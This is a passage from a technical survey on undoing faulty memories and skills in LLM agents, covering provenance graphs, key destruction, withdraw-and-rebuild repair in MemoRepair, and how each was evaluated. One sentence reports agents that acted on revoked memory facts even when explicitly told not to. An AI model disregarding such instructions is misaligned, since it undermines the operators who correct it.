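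To forget a source, the system changes $S$ so that nobody can compute that source's value again. Without that value, nobody can compute the keys to anything derived from the source, directly or indirectly. The whole closure becomes unreadable at once, even in old backups, without the system having to find the copies. An operator can also forget a single derived item, such as a wrong lesson, and whatever came from it, while keeping everything else.

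Destroying encryption keys suits a leaked password better than a faulty rule. With a faulty rule, the accountant needs to read the items that depend on it, directly or indirectly, to decide which are sound, and can't read them once the keys are destroyed. For ordinary faults, the dependency graph is enough without destroying any keys.

### What the two rules achieved

Ameur and colleagues tested the rules on ten long conversations with 5,953 messages. They planted 71 secrets, such as a door code and the name of a building manager. The small model Qwen2.5-7B wrote the memories in two ways. In one, it summarised each whole session and extracted facts, with access to three earlier memories. In the other, it extracted facts from four messages at a time, without access to earlier memories.

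The user then asked the system to forget the messages containing the secrets. The researchers acted as an attacker with every file and all current keys, and counted the secrets that had left any trace.

| How the system forgot the 71 messages | Traces left after whole-session writing | Traces left after four-message writing |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the records | 70 | 70 |
| Destroyed the key to each message | 67 | 69 |
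| LinEra with the attributed rule | 13 | 0 |
| LinEra with the sound rule | 0 | 0 |

When the system destroyed only the keys to the messages, the attacker could still read the exact secret from a derived memory in 60 of the 67 cases. The other traces were weaker, such as a summary that mentioned a door code without giving it. All 13 traces under the attributed rule were of this weaker kind.

The sound rule reached zero by erasing many memories. When the system had to forget a random 1% of all messages, the rule erased 73.0% of the memories derived from whole sessions, but only 3.8% of those derived from four-message windows.

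#### The fan-in law

The difference comes from fan-in, the number of original messages behind a memory, counting those that reached it through older summaries. Suppose a memory has fan-in $f$ and the user forgets each message with probability $p$. The memory survives only if the user forgets none of its $f$ messages:

$$P(\text{survives}) = (1-p)^f$$

If each memory depends on four messages and 1% of messages are forgotten, the system keeps $0.99^4 \approx 0.961$ of its memories and loses 3.9%. If each memory depends on 180 messages, the system keeps $0.99^{180} \approx 0.164$ and loses about 84%.

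The average fan-in for whole-session writing was 181.5, but the measured loss was 73.0%, lower than that average would predict. Most of the gap arises because fan-in varies. Early memories depend on few messages and late ones on hundreds, so the early ones survive much more often than a memory with average fan-in would. For example, if half the memories had a fan-in of 20 and half had 340, the average would be 180. But 82% of the first half and 3% of the second would survive, so the total loss would be about 57%.

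Ameur and colleagues used the actual distribution of fan-ins to predict a loss of 77.2%. The remaining four-point difference from the measured loss may be due to chance, since the measurement averages three random draws and memories that share messages disappear together.

Closures also grow with time if the agent writes new memories from old ones. In a simulation, forgetting one message typically affected 1,400 other items in a store of about 10,000, and about 13,000 in a store of 100,000. When the agent wrote memories only from original messages, the number stayed at nine.

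#### What rewriting the lost memories restored

Forgetting so much made the agent much worse at answering questions from its memory, even when the messages with the answers had survived. The researchers had the same model rewrite the lost memories from what remained. They scored each answer out of 100 by how closely its words matched the correct answer.

| Condition | Whole-session writing | Four-message writing |
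|---|---|---|
| Nothing forgotten | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| 1% of messages forgotten | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| 1% forgotten, then memories rewritten | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| 10% of messages forgotten | 2.0 | 26.6 |
| 10% forgotten, then memories rewritten | 27.3 | 31.9 |

After the user deleted 1% of messages, the model had to rewrite the memories for 169 of the 272 sessions when each memory covered a whole session, but for only 57 windows when each covered a short window. Memories of short windows therefore took less work to repair, and they also led to better answers from the start. The models that wrote the memories in these tests had at most seven billion parameters, and a stronger model might lose less information when it summarises a whole session.

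Existing products may need changes to get this benefit. Mem0, an open-source memory system, shows its memory writer the last ten messages by default. In a run with 60 messages, using the sound rule to forget the messages that contained secrets left only 3 of 130 memories.

#### What this means for the invoice skill

Reverting a skill is harder than forgetting random messages, because the agent may have had the skill in its context all week. If the faulty skill was in context when the agent wrote each of the week's 40 memories, a rollback that must not miss any dependency has to treat all 40 as dependent on the skill. Deleting them all would lose as much as restoring last week's snapshot.

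The closure would be smaller if a separate step wrote each memory from a few messages. If that step received only a supplier's email when it recorded the supplier's new bank details, that memory would have no link to the rule. "Supplier X double-bills" would stay in the closure, because it is based on rejections the agent made with the rule in its context.

### Choosing context so that forgetting stays small

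A harness can also limit how much a rollback has to delete by controlling what the model sees when it answers. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, notes that chat systems usually include the latest exchange in the next prompt. Each reply then depends on the one before it, so the system would have to delete everything after a message to forget it completely. A running summary has a similar effect, because every reply that draws on it depends on every message it covers.

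Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, retrieves up to five past messages that closely match the user's question, without automatically adding the latest ones. It logs which messages went into each reply. When a user asks it to forget something, it finds the matching messages, traces the logged links from them, and deletes every reply that depended on them.

In one test, 100 invented people each gave a model ten facts about themselves and then asked it to forget one. When two OpenAI models kept the whole conversation and were told to remove the fact, they still answered a question about it correctly in 96% and 98.5% of cases. With DeLLM, both answered it correctly in 2.5% of cases, and they still answered every question about the facts they were supposed to keep.

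Deleting messages by similarity did much worse. For 20 of these people, matching DeLLM's rate of forgetting required a threshold so loose that accuracy on the facts that should have been kept fell from 100% to 25.8%.

Showing the model so little of the conversation can reduce accuracy. On one set of long conversations, DeLLM's accuracy was 5 and 7 percentage points lower than that of the same models with the full history. On another set, with longer messages, its accuracy was higher than with the full history, perhaps because the models had less irrelevant text to read.

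### Recording too much or too little

Whether a graph is useful depends on how finely it tracks changes. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on values that an assistant works out from a person's records. One example is a list of important contacts, which the person might define as anyone they have met a certain number of times in recent weeks.

One method tracked whole sources, such as the calendar, and marked a value as out of date whenever anything in its sources changed. Something in those sources had always changed, so the method marked more than 99% of the still-correct values as out of date. It found the real changes only because it had the assistant recompute nearly every value.

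Another method tracked only the records the model cited when it worked out the value. It detected every change the person made to a definition, but it missed new records that should have counted. For example, if the person meets someone new several times, the new contact belongs on the list, but none of the records behind the old list has changed.

The invoice agent could make the same mistake after the rollback if it has stored "We owe Supplier X nothing", citing the invoices it has paid. When the accountant reopens the rejected invoices, that statement becomes false, although every record it cites is still correct. The graph can show what the agent used, but not everything that should change the answer. Totals, lists and claims that something doesn't exist are safer to work out again after any large correction.

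### What the graph does not cover

A recorder misses reads and edits that bypass it. LinEra logs what passes through the memory system, so its graph has no arrow when a tool reads the memory files directly or a script adds a line to AGENTS.md without the model seeing the edit. The company can reduce this problem by making the memory system the only way to reach stored items, or by counting everything the agent opened during a session as a parent.

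Other sources may contain the same information. If a user gives a door code in two messages, forgetting one leaves the other. In Ohrimenko's example, a user asks the system to forget "I live in Paris" but has also mentioned running beside the Seine. The graph has no arrow between these messages because the user wrote both.

Sources can also depend on what the agent did. The lemma behind the sound rule assumes that sources are independent, which is reasonable for a user chatting about their life but often false for an agent that acts. When a supplier writes to complain about a rejection, the complaint enters the graph as a new source with no parents, even though the 30-day rule led to it. The complaint, and any lesson the agent draws from it alone, would therefore be outside that rule's closure. The harness could recover some of these links by connecting each reply to the email it answers,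 but it would still miss a supplier that changed how it bills without writing back.

The graph doesn't cover what the model's weights already contain, including anything added by training on the agent's records. It also omits copies that left the system before the rollback, such as the other team's invoice skill, unless someone logged the copying. LinEra's keys make old backups of the encrypted store unreadable, but they don't affect a memory that someone exported as plain text.

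Like the log of external effects, the graph belongs outside the state that the company rolls back. Otherwise, restoring last week's memory store would erase the arrows recorded during the faulty week.

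## Rebuilding what depended on the reverted item

A provenance graph gives the accountant a list of items that may be wrong. The accountant can leave them in use, withdraw them all, or withdraw them all and rebuild the ones that still have enough sound material to work from.

The choice matters for the cash-forecast skill, which used the invoice skill's results for a week. Suppose the 14 wrongly rejected invoices total $42,000, and the saved forecast shows $60,000 in the bank at the end of the month. The company will actually have $18,000. If the accountant leaves the forecast in use, a manager may approve a $30,000 purchase that the company can't afford. Withdrawing the forecast prevents that mistake but leaves the manager without one. To rebuild it, the accountant runs the cash-forecast skill again on the corrected list of invoices. That skill's text can stay, because it never contained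 the 30-day rule.

Waiting for dependent items to fail is risky because an outdated skill may produce no error, as *Repo2Skill-Evo* points out, and the faulty forecast would then look like any other.

### Leaving, withdrawing and rebuilding compared

*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested all three choices in 50 simulated scenarios. An assistant received 24 facts about a supply chain, six of them wrong. It answered yes-or-no questions from these facts, stored its conclusions, and used them in later answers. The test software corrected each wrong fact 20 steps after it arrived and repeated the questions at the end.

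| Treatment of conclusions that depended on a corrected fact | Wrong final answers per run, GPT-5.6 Luna | Wrong final answers per run, DeepSeek Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Left in use | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Withdrawn | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Withdrawn and rebuilt | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Withdrawing the conclusions without rebuilding them was no better than leaving them, and may have been worse. Only about a quarter of them were wrong, so withdrawal probably also removed sound conclusions the assistant needed. In a separate test with 462 questions, however, removing only a wrong conclusion raised accuracy from 90.7% to 99.6%.

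PACMI, a system from Wang and colleagues, marks dependent claims as needing verification. For questions about the present, its search adds 0.12 to the score of an active memory and 0.04 to one that needs verification, and subtracts 0.22 from one that newer evidence has replaced. The agent can therefore still find a doubtful claim, which is useful if the claim is right but harmful if it is wrong.

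Marking an item as revoked is weak protection on its own. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five memory systems and found that none reliably kept revoked facts from the agent. Some agents acted on those facts even when explicitly instructed not to. To withdraw an item properly, the system must exclude it from search results.

### How MemoRepair works

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe a system that withdraws everything affected and then rebuilds part of it. The system responds when someone deletes an item, corrects one, or changes a tool that stored procedures rely on. It works in six steps:

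1. Find the closure of the bad item from the provenance records.
2. Withdraw the closure. The agent can no longer use any of these items.
3. Choose a repair method for each item. Software recomputes results that it can reproduce exactly. A model rewrites summaries and skills if enough sound material remains. Skills held in a model's weights need further training. The system permanently removes anything it has no way to repair.
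4. Select the repairs that are worth their cost.
5. Carry out and validate the repairs, starting with the items that others need.
6. Return an item to use only if it passes its checks and every affected item it needs has passed too. Failed items stay withdrawn, along with anything that needs them.

For the invoice agent, the plan might look like this:

| Item | Repair | What has to be ready first |
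|---|---|---|
| List of accepted invoices | Recompute it, with a person checking for real duplicates | The reverted invoice skill |
| Cash forecast | Recompute it | The corrected list |
| Weekly report | Rewrite it | The corrected list |
| "Supplier X double-bills" | Remove it, unless other evidence supports it | Nothing |
| Skill that holds payments to such suppliers | Remove it, unless other evidence supports it | Nothing |

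The emails to suppliers are outside the agent's memory and need compensation instead.

### Why withdrawal comes first

The agent may keep working during repairs. If it can still read "Supplier X double-bills", it may hold another payment and store a new memory about it. That memory would not be on the list the system drew up at the start. A rebuilt item could also pick up the old error, as when a model rewriting the weekly report might copy a figure from the old forecast. Withdrawing the whole closure before repairs begin prevents both problems.

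Withdrawing the affected items leaves the agent without them for a time. When Zhao and colleagues skipped the withdrawal step, repair took 52% as long, but every affected item stayed in use until the repair finished.

Database systems have long used the same order. When someone deletes a fact, the 1993 algorithm Delete/Rederive first removes every conclusion that depended on it, then restores those that still follow from other facts. *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (2017) compares it with a later method that avoids needless deletions by checking whether a conclusion has other support before removing it. Checking first works well when exact rules determine which conclusions follow. An agent's lessons rarely follow from exact rules, so it is safer to keep them out of use while someone checks them.

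The correction may also arrive while a task is under way. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops the steps that depend on the changed data and lets the others continue. The system checks each result again before releasing it, in case another correction has arrived. If its records don't show exactly what a step read, it reruns more of the task, and if necessary all of it. In 15,939 test runs, it released no outdated results. On two existing applications, it made 41% and 56% fewer model calls than a full restart.

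### Choosing which repairs are worth their cost

MemoRepair gives each possible repair a value and a cost, then solves this problem:

$$\max_x \sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i \le x_j \text{ whenever } i \text{ needs } j$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the system repairs item $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $w_i$ is the value of the repair, $c_i$ is its cost, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost counts. Under the condition, the system can repair an item only if it also repairs everything that item depends on.

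Suppose $\lambda = 0.3$. A summary has value 1 and cost 5, so its net value is $1 - 0.3 \times 5 = -0.5$. A skill that needs the summary has value 2 and cost 3, for a net value of $2 - 0.3 \times 3 = 1.1$.

| Choice | Net value |
|---|---|
| Repair neither | 0 |
| Repair only the summary | −0.5 |
| Repair only the skill | Not allowed |
| Repair both | 0.6 |

The best choice is to repair both, even though the summary isn't worth repairing on its own. A method that judged items one at a time would reject the summary and lose the skill too. The pair's net value is $3 - 8\lambda$, so the system would leave both withdrawn if $\lambda$ were above 0.375.

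#### Why a minimum cut finds the best choice

Twenty items allow more than a million selections, but the system doesn't have to try them all. It can represent the problem as a network of pipes between two ends, "repair" and "leave".

Each item with a positive net value has a pipe to the "repair" end, with a capacity equal to that value. Each item with a negative net value has a pipe to the "leave" end, with a capacity equal to the loss. Each item also has a pipe to anything it needs, and these pipes cannot be cut. The task is to separate the two ends by cutting pipes with the smallest total capacity. The items still connected to the "repair" end are the ones to repair.

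In the example, cutting either the skill's pipe or the summary's pipe separates the ends. Cutting the skill's pipe means the company repairs neither item and gives up a value of 1.1. Cutting the summary's pipe means it repairs both and accepts a smaller loss of 0.5.

This works for any number of items because the size of a cut always equals the gains given up plus the losses accepted. The smallest cut therefore leaves the greatest net value, and the uncuttable pipes ensure that no item is kept without the items it depends on. Standard algorithms find the smallest cut quickly.

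The solution is exact only for the values and costs supplied, which someone has to estimate. If total cost has a fixed limit, the problem is harder in general and a single cut no longer solves it.

The rule may also exclude few or no candidates. When Chae and colleagues recreated it in their tests with $\lambda = 0.3$, it selected all 2,659. They had given every item a value of 1 and scaled the costs to average 1, so an item had a negative net value only if its cost was more than 3.3 times the average.

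### What MemoRepair achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on records from ToolBench, a set of tasks that use software tools, and MemoryArena, a set of long tasks that rely on memory. They compared it with six existing memory systems: Mem0, Zep/Graphiti, MemR³, A-MEM, O-Mem and TierMem. After a deletion, correction or tool change, these systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in use, while MemoRepair left none.

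MemoRepair returned far fewer items than it withdrew. The table counts only items for which the system had chosen a repair method, and compares MemoRepair with attempting every possible repair.

| Test and event | Returned by MemoRepair | Returned when attempting every repair | MemoRepair's cost, with every repair as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 22.4% | 24.6% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, correction | 45.1% | 48.8% | 0.57 |
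| ToolBench, tool change | 36.5% | 38.7% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.1% | 5.5% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, correction | 33.1% | 35.6% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena, tool change | 17.0% | 18.4% | 0.64 |

The selection rule returned more than 90% of what the full attempt did. In all six cases, it also returned more items at a lower cost than a simpler rule that ranked repairs by value relative to cost. But even the full attempt returned less than half of the items. Deletions on MemoryArena were the hardest, because many records and answers could not be recomputed without the deleted item. Corrections went better because they supply a replacement to build from, as the accountant's corrected invoice list would.

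When a skill had been trained into a model's weights, repairing the memory store stopped the agent from using outdated stored items but barely changed what the model had learned. Retraining alone suppressed most of the unwanted knowledge, but 83.4% of later actions still used outdated information from the store. Doing both stopped the agent from using any outdated stored items and suppressed most of the unwanted knowledge in the model.

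### What the zero and the task score mean

MemoRepair's score of zero follows from its design. If the provenance records are complete and the system withdraws everything those records link to the bad item, no affected item can remain in use. A method that withdrew everything and repaired nothing also scored zero.

The result depends heavily on those records being complete, because one missing link can hide an item and everything derived from it. When the researchers deleted 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of affected items stayed in use, and deleting 5% raised that to 61.8%.

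An affected item isn't necessarily wrong. The six systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of affected items in use, but that includes any that were still correct. In Chae and colleagues' tests, most dependents were still correct.

The paper also reports a task score, but the researchers calculated it from the status of the stored items and did not observe whether the agent completed its tasks:

$$s_t = 1 - \frac{|U_t| + \tfrac{1}{2}|L_t|}{|A_t|}$$

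For a task $t$, $A_t$ is the set of affected items the task uses, $U_t$ is the subset without a validated replacement, and $L_t$ is the subset whose old version is still in use. Suppose a task uses four affected items. If the system leaves all four in use, the score is $1 - (4 + 2)/4 = -0.5$. If it withdraws all four, the score is 0. If it also rebuilds two of them, the score is 0.5.

The formula therefore ranks withdrawing items above leaving them in use, whatever the agent does next. Chae and colleagues' count of actual wrong answers did not support that ranking. MemoRepair's task scores are useful for comparing how many items different repair policies restore, but they aren't evidence that agents did better work.

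### Rebuilding fewer items

A system can sometimes skip dependents that the correction cannot change. Suppose the agent reviews any supplier that delivers late or double-bills, and Supplier Y delivers late. The late delivery is enough to require a review, so withdrawing a claim that Supplier Y double-bills doesn't change the decision. Chae and colleagues use the term "certificate" for a set of sources that settles a conclusion by itself. By recording only the smallest certificate for each conclusion, they cut the number of rebuilt conclusions from 10.8 to fewer than five per run, with almost no loss of accuracy.

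This doesn't help with the cash forecast, because changing any invoice changes the total. It also saves money only if software can record the certificates cheaply. Using a separate model to pick out the relevant sources took at least 12,500 tokens per run and saved no more than about 2,500 tokens.

### Checking that the rebuilt item is right

A model may be unable to correct a value even when it knows the value is out of date. When Xu and colleagues had four open-weight models recompute values such as the list of important contacts, each model got at most 25% of the changed values right, while software that applied the person's definitions exactly got at least 91%. Having the model write a program and running it on structured records closed most of the gap. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, got 91.8% right when given every relevant record, but it had to read up to 44,000 tokens each time.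 The cash forecast is mostly addition, so ordinary software should calculate it.

The rebuilt item then needs a check of its content as well as its format. In MemoRepair's tests, checking format alone wrongly passed items 88.6% of the time, and checking task performance alone, 29.8%. The full set of checks reduced this to zero, though Zhao and colleagues warn that an item that passes may still be wrong in a later situation.

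*OpenSkill* (2026), for example, reports 25 tasks in which a skill passed tests that the system had generated but failed the real ones. Some of the outputs were well-formed data files with wrong numbers. The accountant can easily check the new cash forecast, because it should be exactly $42,000 lower than the old one if nothing else has changed.

### Whether the agent then completes its task

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, measured recovery in 150 simulated shopping, travel and customer-support cases where a faulty memory had led an agent to a wrong answer. With the faulty memory already identified, the repair system traced what depended on it, kept anything with independent support, and reran only the affected steps needed for a new answer.

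| Repair method | Cases with a correct new answer | Corrected cases that failed again |
|---|---|---|
| Trace dependencies and rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% |
| Trace dependencies and rerun nearly everything | 84.0% | 7.1% |
| Have a model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% |
| Erase all memories | 40.7% | 19.7% |
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% |

For the last column, the researchers gave a fresh agent the repaired memory and repeated the user's final request. More than a quarter of the cases that selective rerunning had corrected went wrong again. Rerunning nearly everything made repairs more likely to last, but took 24 model calls per case instead of about six.

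The test for independent support was lenient, because one trusted source was enough to keep an item even if it supported only part of that item. Of 143 derived memories that the system considered removing, 141 passed. When Chae and colleagues adapted the test to their own scenarios, it triggered no rebuilding, because every affected conclusion had at least one other source. Such a test could keep "Supplier X double-bills" in use because of one genuine duplicate from last year, even if all the other evidence came from the 30-day rule. A person should check whether the remaining evidence supports the whole claim, and may need to replace the claim with a narrower one, such as "Supplier X sent one duplicate last year."
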